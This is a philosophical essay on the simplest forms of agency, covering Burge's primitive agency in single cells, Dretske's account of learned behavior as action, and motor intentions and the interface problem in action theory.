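Tyler Burge thinks a paramecium acts whenever it swims or eats, whereas Steward doubts that it acts at all because she doubts that it has anything to settle. Burge argued for his view in *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) and *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He calls this agency primitive because it requires no beliefs, desires, intentions or perception. As Pollon explains in *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), Burge thinks that philosophers who insist on such states "hyper-intellectualize" agency. He sees human intentional action as a more complex form of what single cells already do.

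### Why agency comes before perception

Burge distinguishes perceiving from merely sensing, so a paramecium could find food without perceiving anything. Gross, in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*, illustrates the distinction with one of Burge's examples, a salmon swimming back to its breeding grounds. The fish moves its head from side to side, sampling the water on its left and right for chemical traces left from its journey to the sea, and then heads toward the stronger concentration. We can explain how the salmon stays on course by describing this sampling and its connection to the muscles, without having to say that the salmon represents where its breeding grounds are.

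Burge treats perceptual constancy, the stability of how something looks as conditions change, as the mark of perception, which sensing alone lacks. Black print, for example, still looks black in sunlight, even though it then reflects far more light than white paper does indoors. Burge argues that to explain this, scientists have to attribute to the visual system states that represent the surface accurately or inaccurately. Navigating is one of his standard examples of action, so a salmon finding its way home could be acting even if it relied entirely on sensing.

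Burge also has a theoretical reason to explain agency before perception. He thinks what an animal's perceptions are about depends partly on what it needs and how it behaves to meet those needs. If actions always required perceptions to guide them, it would be hard to see how either could have come first. This reason isn't decisive, though. Gross notes that, for Burge, the behavior that gives perceptions their content can include passive responses such as blushing, so perhaps an animal could perceive without ever acting.

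### What makes behavior an action

Burge describes primitive action as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that issues from its "central behavioral capacities". He doesn't offer this as a definition. It guides his thinking about a list of examples, which includes eating, swimming, hunting, navigating, mating and caring for young. We can separate four conditions in it:

- **Whole organism.** When a woman turns her head toward a noise, *she* turns it. The rapid eye movements she makes at the same time belong only to her visual system. The condition doesn't require every part of the body to move, or raising an arm would fail it.
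- **Coordination.** The organism's central capacities make its subsystems work together.
- **Source.** The behavior comes from those central capacities, and not just from a subsystem or from outside. A paramecium that drifts in a current isn't swimming.
- **Function.** The behavior is of a kind that helps the organism survive long enough to mate.

Pollon argues that Burge distinguishes action from passive behavior mainly by whether it comes from the individual's central capacities. Coughing, sneezing and shivering are useful, and we say that the whole person coughs or shivers. Burge nevertheless calls them passive, because peripheral systems normally produce them. Coughing to get someone's attention, however, is an action.

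The table applies the conditions to some simple cases. Burge gives all the verdicts himself except those on the bacterium and on digestion, which are inferred from what he says about similar cases.

| Behavior | Action? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A bacterium swims toward food | Probably | The whole cell moves itself, and this helps it survive |
| A paramecium turns its mouth toward food | Yes | The whole body turns in order to eat |
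| The paramecium's gullet expands | No | Only a subsystem does this |
| An amoeba eats | Yes | The whole cell takes part |
| An animal digests its food | No | Only a subsystem does this |
| A man shivers | No | A peripheral system produces the shivering |
| A deer freezes in headlights | No | The reaction shuts down its central capacities |
| A plant grows | No | Burge doesn't count growth as behavior |

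The line between an organism's actions and its other processes can be fine. An amoeba, for example, eats by flowing around its prey and then digests it. The eating is an action because it involves the whole cell, while the digestion isn't an action because it takes place in a small sac inside the cell.

These conditions do not require behavior to be flexible, and Burge accepts that the simplest agency may be "just reaction". He therefore does not need to take a side in a dispute described in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026). Some biologists think that organisms that seem to pursue goals are only carrying out routines directed by their genes. Others find it hard to believe that genes determine whether a hare fleeing a fox darts left or right. For Burge, the hare is acting as long as it coordinates its own running, whether or not its genes determine which way it darts.

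White blood cells are a hard case for Burge's whole-organism condition. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) discusses a film in which an immune cell seems to chase a bacterium, and asks whether it is wrong to see purpose there. The cell crawls toward its target and engulfs it much as an amoeba would. But the cell is part of a person, so by Burge's condition it isn't acting, and the person isn't chasing the bacterium either. It may seem arbitrary to treat such similar movements differently. Burge could answer that the amoeba feeds itself, whereas the white blood cell protects the larger organism and often dies doing so.

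Plants are harder for Burge to exclude. Growth involves the whole plant, comes from within it and helps it survive, and hormones coordinate growth in different parts. Burge excludes plants because people don't usually think of them as behaving, but Pollon points out that biologists often do. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, think that sunflowers, which turn to follow the sun, may well be agents. Burge could say that a sunflower has no central capacities, but he would then need to explain where an amoeba's central capacities are.

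Burge's account of primitive agency fits the spider's walking much better than the tongue movements of the man who is reading. Walking clearly helps the spider survive, but the man's idle tongue movements have no obvious function. Since Burge isn't giving a definition, he could still count them as actions, but he would need some other reason to do so.

### Natural norms

A paramecium that turns toward food and misses it has failed, whereas a stone rolling downhill can't succeed or fail. Burge explains the difference with what he calls natural norms, which are standards of success and failure that apply whether or not anyone sets or accepts them. Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, quotes him as saying that they hold independently of any individual's "having a positive or negative attitude" toward them. Even if the paramecium doesn't want the food and nobody is watching,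 it has failed because eating has the function of nourishing it and this attempt didn't.

Burge adopts a theory of biological function on which a trait has a function if it exists because of what it did for the organism's ancestors. Eating has the function of nourishing animals because it nourished their ancestors, which therefore had more offspring. The theory gives a clear answer in most cases, but what helped an animal's ancestors isn't always good for the animal now. A dog that eats a whole bag of kibble is doing what helped its ancestors survive when food was scarce, though it may make itself ill. And a paramecium that formed by chance would have no ancestors, so its eating would have no function, even though it would starve if it didn't eat.

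Burge holds that perception has a separate natural norm, accuracy. Vicente discusses Burge's example of an animal that runs away at every sound. If there is usually no danger, the animal keeps misrepresenting its surroundings, but running may still help it survive. Burge concludes that representing things accurately isn't a biological function, since natural selection favors a representation for its useful effects and not for its accuracy as such. Vicente replies that selection could give one state two biological functions, to indicate something and to cause a response, and that the state could perform one well and the other badly. Primitive agency doesn't depend on who is right, because a creature that represents nothing can still fail to get food.

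### Other accounts of the simplest agents

"Defining Agency" (2009), by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, bases the norms of action on an organism's present needs, not its ancestry. It sets three main conditions for agency. The first, individuality, is that an agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity, as a cell does by building and repairing its membrane. The second, asymmetry, is that the agent regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and doesn't just undergo them. A leaf blowing in the wind fails this condition. The third, normativity, is that this regulation can succeed or fail by the agent's own standards. For a simple organism, the basic standard is whether it keeps itself alive.

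On this account, the paramecium that came together by chance could act because it would have to find food to survive, whereas a thermostat could not because the temperature it regulates makes no difference to its own survival. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2026) traces the most basic kind of agent to a protocell, a very simple forerunner of living cells, which interacts with its environment in order to stay alive. This standard is even less demanding than Burge's. A cell that pumps out excess salt also regulates an exchange with its surroundings that helps keep it alive, but Burge would call this the work of a subsystem. The account therefore needs some way to distinguish what a cell does from the processes that maintain it. It also risks excluding some human actions, since a man lighting a cigarette is acting even though smoking is bad for him. Defenders can reply that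 habits and social life bring further norms, but then survival can't be the only source of an agent's standards.

Fermín Fulda is more concerned with the idea that agency requires thought. In *Natural Agency* (2017), he argues that this idea forces us to regard bacteria as either automata or thinkers. Neither is plausible, because bacteria adapt too well to be automata but lack the open-ended abilities of a thinker. Fulda's ecological alternative locates agency in how an organism responds to what its environment offers, such as food to approach or poison to avoid. He and Burge agree that a creature can act without thinking. But Burge looks for central capacities inside the organism, whereas Fulda looks at how the organism as a whole deals with its surroundings, so he doesn't need to find such capacities in a bacterium.

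In his chapter "Minimal agency" in Ferrero's *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, the biophysicist Hans van Hateren argues that an agent must have an internal process that in effect estimates its own fitness. Fitness here is roughly how good the organism's chances of surviving and reproducing are. The organism makes larger random changes to itself or its behavior when the estimate is low than when it is high. Because the estimate controls the size of these random changes, the organism's behavior is neither a fixed routine nor pure chance, which is similar to what Steward wanted from settling. The theory excludes creatures that Burge would count as agents, since an organism could coordinate its swimming perfectly by a fixed routine without estimating anything.

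Babcock and McShea instead ask whether the guidance comes from inside. They compare a swimmer whom a rip current carries out to sea with one who swims out to escape some noisy children. Both move steadily away from the shore, but only the second is acting, because her own wants direct her movement. Similarly, a bacterium following a trail of food controls its flagellum, the whip-like filament that propels it, while a falling rock controls no part of itself.

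It can be hard to say which guidance is internal, though. A dung beetle uses polarized light from the sky to roll its ball straight away from the dung pile. When researchers blocked beetles' view of the sky with small shields, the beetles lost their way. Babcock and McShea conclude that the light guides the beetle, but the beetle is surely acting when it follows that light. They can reply that the beetle has an internal drive to get away, as the second swimmer does. In that case, internal guidance can't mean that all the directions come from inside.

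### Could any evidence refute Burge?

Pollon objects that Burge's account is trivial because no biological finding could show that it is wrong. The objection begins with the central capacities that are supposed to distinguish eating from shivering. Burge says that in large animals, central processes are roughly those that the central nervous system controls, and that we can begin to draw a similar line in a paramecium. Pollon tries several ways of drawing this line and finds that none gives the results Burge wants.

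In a paramecium, the nucleus is the obvious candidate for a central capacity, but it helps to regulate nearly everything the cell does, including digestion. The cell's membrane and internal skeleton control its swimming more directly. But they also control how materials enter and leave the cell, which isn't an action, and they don't directly control reproduction. Even in large animals, control by the central nervous system doesn't distinguish actions from passive behavior, since the brain also controls shivering, coughing and sneezing. Burge could limit central capacities to the brain's two large hemispheres, which would count eating and navigating as actions but not shivering. But much of what the hemispheres do involves perception and planning, so action would then depend on representation, and a paramecium couldn't act.

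Burge's defenders can reply that his examples matter more than his description of what they have in common. Burge doubts that there is any independent test for whole-organism agency, and says that it matters as much that an amoeba is *eating* as that its behavior is coordinated. People could recognize water long before they knew its chemical composition, and we may likewise be able to recognize actions before anyone can explain what they have in common. Biologists may later correct some of the examples.

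Pollon answers that if every example is open to correction, Burge's account is compatible with any theory of action. A causal theorist could agree that swimming is an action, but only when beliefs and desires explain it, and say that the paramecium only appears to act. Someone else could count anything that seems to move independently as an agent. People see agency in shapes moving on a screen, and even in the wind and the sea, so our intuitive judgments don't obviously support Burge's list over a much longer one.

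This is a strong reply to the defense, but it doesn't show that Burge's original position is trivial. He says that paramecia act without representing anything, which causal theorists deny. His view becomes compatible with theirs only if his defenders give up this claim, and they have no reason to do so. The objection does show that Burge hasn't explained why the paramecium's swimming is an action and a man's shivering isn't.

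The best way to fill this gap is to look for coordination instead of a central part. An organism might have central capacities because it can bring its subsystems together in one course of action when its needs conflict, wherever in its body this happens. A paramecium, for example, can't swim toward food and away from danger if both lie in the same direction. Biologists could present it with such conflicts and see whether it responds as a unit or its parts pull in different directions. Pollon warns that appealing to coordination in general would count digestion and daily rhythms as agency, so the test would have to concern movements of the whole body. The test might also overturn some of Burge's verdicts. A deer can't both freeze and run, and if it froze only when hiding was safer than running, freezing would look like something the deer does. That would be awkward for Burge, but it would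 also show that evidence can count against the account.

Pollon's own proposal relies on similar evidence. He argues that even very simple organisms, such as the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* and the tiny crustacean *Daphnia*, respond to several things at once and move toward the best overall place to be, given their often competing needs. He calls this "utopic behavior" and suggests that it is the basic form of agency. Biologists can test whether a given organism behaves this way, and a spider on the hunt probably does. But Pollon distinguishes utopic behavior from other behavior by the organism's change of location, and many human actions, such as the committee member's vote, don't involve going anywhere.

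## Dretske on learned behavior as action

Burge appeals to what swimming did for a paramecium's ancestors to explain why its swimming can succeed or fail. Fred Dretske thinks that whether something acts depends on its own past. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argues that an animal acts when what it has learned explains why it moves as it does. A spider that builds its web purely by instinct isn't acting, but a bird that turns away from a butterfly because it has learned that such butterflies taste foul is, even if it doesn't deliberate.

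Dretske's larger aim was to show how reasons can explain behavior that neuroscience also explains. If he goes to the kitchen because he is thirsty and thinks there is still a beer in the fridge, a biologist could in principle explain the same walk by tracing nerve impulses to his muscles. His thirst and his belief then seem to have nothing left to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dretske among the defenders of the causal theory, so he can't deny that reasons are causes. He answers instead that the biologist and the person who cites a reason are explaining different things.

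### A thermostat that opens a garage door

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, starts from the difference between "my arm rose" and "I raised my arm". Dretske holds that raising an arm is a process in which an internal state, C, causes a bodily movement, M, rather than the movement itself. If someone pushes Bonnie's arm, it may move just as it does when she reaches for a cup, but this isn't her behavior because the main cause is outside her. Behavior in this sense includes much that isn't action, and Dretske even applies the word to plants.

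We can ask for two kinds of cause of such a process. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe a garage door at a friend's house that suddenly opens on a warm day. The heat bends a metal strip in the thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause, the event that makes the movement happen when it does.

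A visitor who knew all this might still wonder why the thermostat opens the garage door instead of turning on the air conditioner. Perhaps the friend wired it that way to cool the house, to let the dog out in warm weather, or as a joke. Whatever led him to do it is the structuring cause, which made this kind of event produce this kind of movement. An electrician could describe everything that happened in the wires that afternoon without mentioning this cause.

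Dretske thinks reasons are structuring causes. When a man goes to the kitchen for a beer, a biologist can explain what triggered his movements, while the man's belief about the beer helps explain why he is wired so that his internal state causes those movements rather than others. Dretske now has to show that something like this wiring can occur in an animal without anyone doing the wiring.

### How a bird learns to avoid monarchs

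Dretske uses the example of a young bird that has never met a monarch butterfly to show how an internal state can come to control behavior because of the information it carries. Monarchs store a noxious substance from the milkweed they feed on.

1. When the bird sees a monarch, its visual system goes into a certain state, C. Because C regularly occurs when a monarch is nearby, it carries information about monarchs, as a wide ring in a tree trunk carries information about a year of strong growth. Dretske says that C *indicates* monarchs. It doesn't yet make the bird avoid them.
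2. The bird eats the monarch, which tastes foul.
3. As a result, C comes to cause something it didn't cause before. When the bird next sees a monarch, it turns away.
4. C now has the function of indicating these butterflies, and Dretske counts it as a simple belief about them.

Later, the sight of a monarch triggers C, which makes the bird turn away. To explain why C has this effect, we have to mention what C indicates. If C had indicated some other kind of insect, the foul taste of monarchs would not have made C cause the bird to turn away.

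Dretske borrows his idea of belief from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who described belief as a map "by means of which we steer". He treats an animal's tendency to form such connections when a movement leads to a certain result as a desire for that result. The bird thus has both a belief and a desire, which is what Davidson requires of a reason, but it never has to weigh its options or foresee the taste, because its earlier meals have already determined what it does.

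Dretske's account gives a different view of the woman who grinds coffee out of habit. He could agree with Carruthers that her wish for coffee explains only how the habit began, but reply that reasons normally explain behavior in this way, by explaining how a situation came to produce a response. The man's tongue movements remain a puzzle, since nobody knows whether he learned to make them because of their results.

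Lockery and Stich looked for such a process in real nervous systems and found a close match in *Aplysia*, a sea slug. When something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the slug withdraws its gill. Different sensory neurons respond to touch on different parts of the siphon. If an experimenter repeatedly pairs the activity of one of these neurons with a shock to the tail, that neuron's connection to the neurons that withdraw the gill grows stronger, but an unpaired neuron's connection doesn't. So what a neuron indicates helps explain why it gains more control over the movement.

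This close match poses a problem for Dretske, because gill withdrawal is a reflex. The slug gets the shock whatever it does, just as Pavlov's dogs got meat powder after the bell whatever they did. If learning of any kind were enough for action, a dog would be acting when it salivated at the bell. In Dretske's main model, by contrast, a rat gets food only if it presses a lever while a light is on, so the light comes to control the rat's paw because pressing the lever brings food. Dretske needs to require that the learning depend on the results of the animal's own behavior, or his account will treat trained reflexes as actions.

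### Machines, plants and animals

In "Machines, Plants and Animals: The Origins of Agency" (1999), Dretske uses this account to separate agents from other things that respond usefully to their surroundings. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes his standard for purposeful action: "The thinking must explain the doing." Something can have thoughts and also behave without meeting this standard.

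A household thermostat comes close to meeting the standard. The bend of its metal strip indicates the temperature, and the strip controls the furnace because it indicates the temperature. But an engineer who knew this connected the strip to the furnace. The results of the thermostat's own operation played no part in forming the connection, and the thermostat wired to the garage door would keep opening it however bad the results were.

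Dretske discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color in midsummer. Butlin (2022) notes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that the plant must have some internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change. Botanists say that the plant changes color "in order to" attract pollinators, but Dretske objects that it would change color whether or not it attracted any.

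On a particular occasion, the bird too will turn away from a monarch whether or not that does it any good, and it also avoids viceroys, harmless butterflies that look like monarchs. The bird differs from the plant in its past. It would not have come to avoid monarchs if they had tasted good to it, whereas this plant would have changed color even if no pollinator had ever visited it.

The contrast with machines is less secure, because some machines learn. According to Butlin, Dretske wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial does. Butlin finds this surprising, because *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial neural networks. If the results of a network's outputs shape its connections, the network differs from the thermostat in much the way the bird does, even if a designer built it.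 Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy for machines to meet, and he adds one based on reinforcement learning, a way of training systems through rewards.

### Can past learning explain what a state does now?

Ludwig argues that on Dretske's account the bird's belief comes too late to explain its behavior. C represents noxious butterflies only after it has come to cause the bird to turn away. So the fact that C represents them can't be why it came to have that effect, any more than having a driver's license can explain why someone passed the driving test. C came to have that effect because it indicated noxious butterflies before it represented anything.

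Dretske replied that the belief still points to the real explanation. If we learn that someone has a license, we can infer that she once drove well enough to pass. Ludwig answers that we could then just cite the past, and that a pointer to a cause isn't a cause. Dretske could try to place the content in the present by saying that a state represents whatever it used to indicate. But then tree rings would represent good summers, and almost everything that has lasted for any time would represent something.

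Ludwig also gives a more formal argument, in which he assumes that whatever explains why C causes a particular movement also explains why C causes any movement at all. Together with Dretske's definition of representation, this implies that C causes some movement because what C indicated explains why it causes some movement, which is nonsense. But the assumption is doubtful. Cheap flights to Lisbon may explain why someone went there and not to Rome without explaining why she traveled at all. Dretske's question is of the same kind, since he asks why C causes one movement and not another. However, the objection about timing doesn't need the assumption, and Dretske has no good answer to it.

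That objection damages Dretske's theory of reasons more than his way of picking out actions. He can distinguish the bird's behavior from the plant's using only the bird's earlier meals and the information C carried during them. But he also wanted thought to explain behavior, and if Ludwig is right, information already explained the behavior before there was any thought.

It is also hard to say what the bird thinks. Its internal state C indicates noxious monarchs, but it also indicates monarchs in general, including the occasional harmless one, and the larger group of monarchs and viceroys. Dretske takes C to represent noxious monarchs because they were responsible for the learning. Lockery and Stich compare a rat that gets food for only some of its lever presses while a light is on. By the same reasoning, the rat's internal state would represent only the flashes that led to food, though the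 rat can't tell these from the others and has surely learned about the light. If C instead represents everything that triggers it, the bird can never mistake a viceroy for a monarch, and C is hardly a belief because it can't be wrong.

Lockery and Stich conclude that such states are poor models of human beliefs but useful for explaining animal behavior. To explain why one hungry bird avoids viceroys and another of the same species doesn't, we need to know which butterflies each has eaten as well as how their nervous systems work. Ludwig adds that neuroscientists can look for structuring causes too, as the work on sea slugs shows. That makes it harder for Dretske to give explanations by reasons a subject matter separate from neuroscience, but the bird's history remains just as important.

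Human beliefs raise a further difficulty, because no single movement is tied to each belief. Someone who thinks a friend has insulted him may hit back, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. Ludwig considers whether learning could give a belief a more flexible role, but he can't see how reward would do this, since it strengthens links to particular movements. Dretske's model is therefore least convincing for deliberate action, which the causal theory handles best. It fits habits much better, because a habit links a familiar situation to a particular response.

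### A duplicate with no past

Imagine that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of a bird that has learned to eat red pellets. The copy sees a pellet and pecks at it just as the original would. On Dretske's account, the copy isn't acting, because it has never eaten, so no earlier meal has connected what it sees to its pecking.

Philosophers usually discuss a human version called Swampman. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* names Dretske among the philosophers whose theories the case challenges, because most people feel that Swampman has thoughts like anyone else's. In Ludwig's less exotic version, if you became convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what that person did by citing reasons. Some philosophers think that having thoughts requires a history of contact with the world. Ludwig is willing to grant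 the person thirty years of such contact, as long as learning of Dretske's kind didn't produce the person's dispositions.

Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. An odd consequence is that the copied bird would start to act only after it had eaten a few pellets and found them tasty, because the results of its own pecking would then help to explain why it kept pecking. Yet it would peck exactly as before, and the same internal state would make it do so. Frankfurt would say that it was acting from the first peck, provided it was ready to adjust its aim if the pellet rolled.

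Dretske is right that the copy's pecking can't be explained by red pellets having tasted good to it, since none ever has. That explanation requires a history of learning, but it isn't obvious that the bird needs such a history to be the one doing the pecking.

### Instinct and the spider's web

A spider that builds its first web without having learned how is in a similar position, except that it has a history of natural selection. In 1991, Daniel Dennett asked why learning has to produce the connection between an internal state and a movement, when evolution or a designer could produce the same connection. Butlin is unsatisfied with the easy answer that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents.

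Dretske gives a better answer in *Explaining Behavior*. He argues that natural selection explains why most members of a species have a certain connection between internal states and movement, but not why a given individual has it. Similarly, a choir's policy of admitting only people who can read music explains why all its members can, but not how any of them learned. Spiders that built poor webs may have left fewer offspring, but a given spider's internal states control its legs as they do because of its genes, not because past webs succeeded.

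The comparison with a choir is imperfect because singers exist before they audition, whereas this spider exists, with the genes it has, only because its ancestors' webs caught enough food. *Naturalising Agent Causation* therefore counts the experiences of an organism's ancestors, along with its own, among the structuring causes of its behavior. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* stresses that information must help explain behavior and not be "simply along for the ride". Inherited behavior can meet that condition too. If a state that indicates a loose thread makes the spider pull, and spiders inherited this link because pulling loose threads helped their ancestors, then what the state indicates helps explain the pulling.

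If behavior based on inherited connections counted as action, so would the scarlet gilia's color change, since it presumably helped the plant's ancestors too. But requiring learning isn't the only way to exclude the plant. A spider moves its own legs, fits its web to the gap between the twigs and can change course if a thread breaks. Frankfurt's criterion of readiness to correct a movement and Burge's criterion of coordination by the whole organism both give some reason to treat the spider differently from a plant that changes color, whereas Dretske's test groups them together.

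Dretske could say that he is describing purposeful action, which thought controls, and that web-building is "mere behavior". That would be consistent, but mere behavior would then include a spider building its web, a flower changing color and a man shivering. Philosophers would still have to classify most of the cases that led them to look for a middle category.

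## Motor representations and motor intentions

The way the body controls a movement as it happens may distinguish a spider's web-building from shivering better than Dretske's test does. Frankfurt did not describe the controlling mechanism, but psychologists and neuroscientists have since described one in some detail, mostly by studying how people and monkeys reach for and grasp things.

### One reach, step by step

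Suppose a woman reaches for her mug of coffee. On the model that Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, takes from research on motor control, roughly the following happens:

1. Her visual system passes on the mug's position in terms of the movements needed to reach it, and the handle's shape in terms of the grip that would fit it. The goal state is her hand closed around the handle.
2. An inverse model, which works back from a goal to the means, computes commands that should take her hand from where it is to the handle.
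3. The commands go to her muscles. A copy of them goes to a forward model, which predicts where they will take her hand.
4. The motor system compares this prediction with the goal. If her hand is going to end up to the left of the handle, the commands change at once, before her eyes and skin can register the mistake.
5. Feedback from her senses arrives. Comparing it with the prediction helps to distinguish her own movement from a nudge by someone else. Comparing it with the goal helps the system produce better commands next time.

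The early comparison between prediction and goal gives Frankfurt a partial answer to Aguilar's objection that a finger snap is over before anything could correct it. A forward model can also run before a movement starts, as it does when people rehearse an action in their heads, so the motor system could adjust the commands in advance. But the control would then come before the movement, which is a drawback for Frankfurt.

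People can make these corrections before they are aware of them. In a 1991 experiment by Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod, people reached for a target that sometimes moved while their hand was already moving toward it. They adjusted their reach without trouble, but didn't notice that the target had moved until almost half a second afterward.

In another experiment, people pointed at a green target, with instructions to follow it if it jumped but to stop if it changed color. Sometimes it did both. In a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds, their hands swerved to the new position when they should have stopped. Pacherie takes this to show that a person's conscious intentions don't fully govern the lowest level of control.

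### Grasping with pliers

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, argue that some motor representations specify outcomes, such as grasping, tearing or throwing, and not just joint angles and muscle contractions. If so, not everything to do with an action's purpose comes from outside the motor system.

To test this, researchers can keep the outcome the same and change the movement. Ordinary pliers grasp an object when the hand closes, while reverse pliers grasp it when the hand opens. When monkeys used both, some of the activity in their motor system was linked to grasping whichever way the hand moved. Other experiments compared grasping with the hand and with the mouth. Researchers can also keep the movement the same and change the outcome. A monkey may grasp a piece of food to eat it or to put it somewhere, and a person may make a grasping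 movement with or without an object there to grasp. Here too, some of the motor activity varied with the outcome.

These findings show that motor activity carries information about outcomes, but that isn't enough for it to represent them. Tree rings carry information about past summers without representing them. Following Dretske, Butterfill and Sinigaglia therefore add that the information has to guide what the motor system does. They argue that it does so in planning. The best way to pick up a heavy frying pan depends on whether one is going to carry it or empty it, so the grip has to suit the later action. Monitoring a movement would also be very laborious without representations of outcomes, since the hand alone can vary in more than 20 independent ways.

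The argument from usefulness is weaker than the experimental evidence, because a representation that would be useful to the motor system might not exist. But if both the activity and the grip vary with the outcome, the simplest explanation is that something in the motor system specifies what the movement is for.

### Three levels of intention

Pacherie counts such states as intentions of the lowest kind. She distinguishes three levels:

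- A distal intention is the result of deciding what to do, perhaps well in advance. The woman decides during a meeting that she will have coffee when it ends.
- A proximal intention starts the action and fits it to the situation as she consciously perceives it. She decides to pick up *that* mug now.
- A motor intention sets the details, such as the grip and the path of the hand, and corrects them as the movement unfolds.

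The higher levels can still affect the action after the lower ones take over. If the woman remembers that she has given up caffeine, her distal intention can make her put the mug down. If she sees that it is too full, her proximal intention can make her lift it more slowly.

Not every action needs all three. In *The content of intentions*, Pacherie (2000) borrows an example from John Searle, who is thinking about a problem when he suddenly gets up and paces about the room. He didn't form an intention to pace beforehand, but he is certainly the one pacing. Searle says he has an "intention in action", which causes and guides the movement as it happens and need not be conscious. Pacherie uses motor research to suggest what such an intention might contain. She later defines an action "in the minimal sense" as a bodily movement together with the motor intention that causes and guides it. An *intentional*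 action also requires a proximal intention.

This gives a fairly precise account of action between reflex and intention. The man who brushes his teeth by mistake acts in the minimal sense, because a motor intention guides the brush, even if he has no proximal intention to brush his teeth. Pacherie presents her account as spelling out Frankfurt's notion of guidance, but it is also a causal theory, since the motor intention has to cause the movement.

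The notion of a motor intention may also help with deviant causal chains. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, discuss John, who intends to kneel and propose marriage. When he sees his beloved, emotion overcomes him, his legs go weak and he sinks to his knees. They suggest that he isn't acting because no motor intention comes between his plan and the movement. The same goes for the climber whose hands loosen from nerves. But they claim this only for many such cases, and a harder case would be one where the climber's horror set off the motor program for opening the hands, complete with a goal and corrections. A motor intention would then be part of the chain, but we would still doubt that he let go on purpose. Pacherie could answer that the climber acted only in the minimal sense.

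### Are motor representations intentions?

Butterfill and Sinigaglia agree that motor representations can direct a movement toward an outcome, but they argue that these states are not intentions, because the two differ in format. A route drawn on a map and the same route written out as directions have the same content in different formats. River crossings are easier to count on the map, while landmarks are easier to pick out from the directions, so one can often infer a format from which tasks people find easy or hard.

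People judging whether a picture shows a left or a right hand are less accurate when the hand is in a position that would be awkward for a real one. Rotated letters produce no such effect. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, don't show the effect with the same hand pictures, which suggests that it isn't just due to hands being a different subject from letters. Butterfill and Sinigaglia conclude that most people judge the hands by imagining moving their own, in a format constrained by the body's limits. Similarly, someone can easily suppose that she is touching a distant tree, but she can't imagine, from the inside, reaching out and touching it.

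Intentions differ from motor representations. A tourist can intend to cross seven bridges in 48 hours without having decided which seven. She can express that intention in a sentence and use it in reasoning about where to stay, but no motor representation could specify what she intends.

Pacherie agrees that motor intentions don't have the format of sentences and that people have little access to them, but she calls them intentions because they represent goals and the means to them, and because they cause what they represent. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, objects that some of them break rules that intentions should follow. A person should be able to become aware of an intention, combine it with her beliefs and desires, and so keep it consistent with the rest of her plans.

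Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that motor intentions meet the demand for consistency indirectly, because proximal intentions constrain which motor intentions form, and the higher levels detect anything that goes wrong. This works for the woman with the mug but not for the cases in the middle ground, where there may be no proximal intention to constrain them. The man in the bathroom, for example, meant to fetch his nail scissors and had not planned to brush his teeth.

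The disagreement over the word "intention" affects the standard conception of action, on which all action depends on intention. If every motor representation that guides a movement is an intention, the standard conception survives easily, but "intention" then covers states that no one can report or reason with. O'Shaughnessy's basic intentions raise a similar problem, though he required at least some faint awareness. If Butterfill and Sinigaglia are right, some movements have a purpose that no intention gives them, which is a good reason to recognize a middle category. Their narrower use of the word seems preferable because it preserves the distinction between deciding to do something and having one's hand take the right shape.

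### The interface problem

Separating intentions from motor representations makes it harder to explain how they work together. Butterfill and Sinigaglia imagine someone strapped to a spinning wheel that is about to plunge her into freezing water. There is a lever on one side and a button on the other. She decides that the lever offers the better chance and forms an intention to pull it. Her motor system then represents reaching for, grasping and pulling that lever. The match can't be an accident, but it is hard to explain how an intention, which might be written as a sentence, produces a matching state in a quite different format. Butterfill and Sinigaglia call this the interface problem.

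It would not help to say that seeing the lever causes both states, since she also sees the button and has to decide between the lever and the button. Something might translate the intention into motor terms, but Butterfill and Sinigaglia object that nobody knows how such a translation would work or how to investigate it.

Their own solution is that an intention can borrow its content from a motor representation. Someone who points to a line on a map and says "Follow this route!" specifies the route exactly without describing it. Similarly, a person may imagine making a movement and think "Do that!", where "that" refers to whatever action the motor representation specifies. With experience of grasping, she acquires a concept of grasping that works like this even when she isn't imagining anything. Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that a person has to know which line on the map to point to. An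 intention likewise has to pick out the right motor representation, and the proposal doesn't explain how it does.

They propose an intermediate level of motor schemas, which are stored outlines of familiar actions that leave some settings open, such as the distance to the target and the angle of the elbow in reaching. Practice links each outline to a concept of the action. A devoted figure skating fan may have a concept of a triple salchow from watching others, but only someone who has performed the jump has a concept that can start the movement. *The skill of translating thought into action* accepts that such learned links are probably part of the answer, but finds the account too limited and questions the ban on translation.

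Joshua Shepherd suggests that some intentions have both formats. He cites experiments in which people reached for a target while a screen misrepresented the path of their arm. When they deliberately aimed at a neighboring target to compensate, their errors disappeared, but their reaches then gradually drifted relative to the new aiming point. Shepherd infers that the intention sets the point around which the motor system learns. The experiments show that intention and motor learning are closely connected, but as Mylopoulos and Pacherie point out, two separate states that work closely together could produce the same result.

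*The do-able solution to the interface problem* (2025) instead denies that intentions have the format of sentences, the assumption that gives rise to the problem. If that is right, the main argument for separating intentions from motor representations also needs to be reconsidered.

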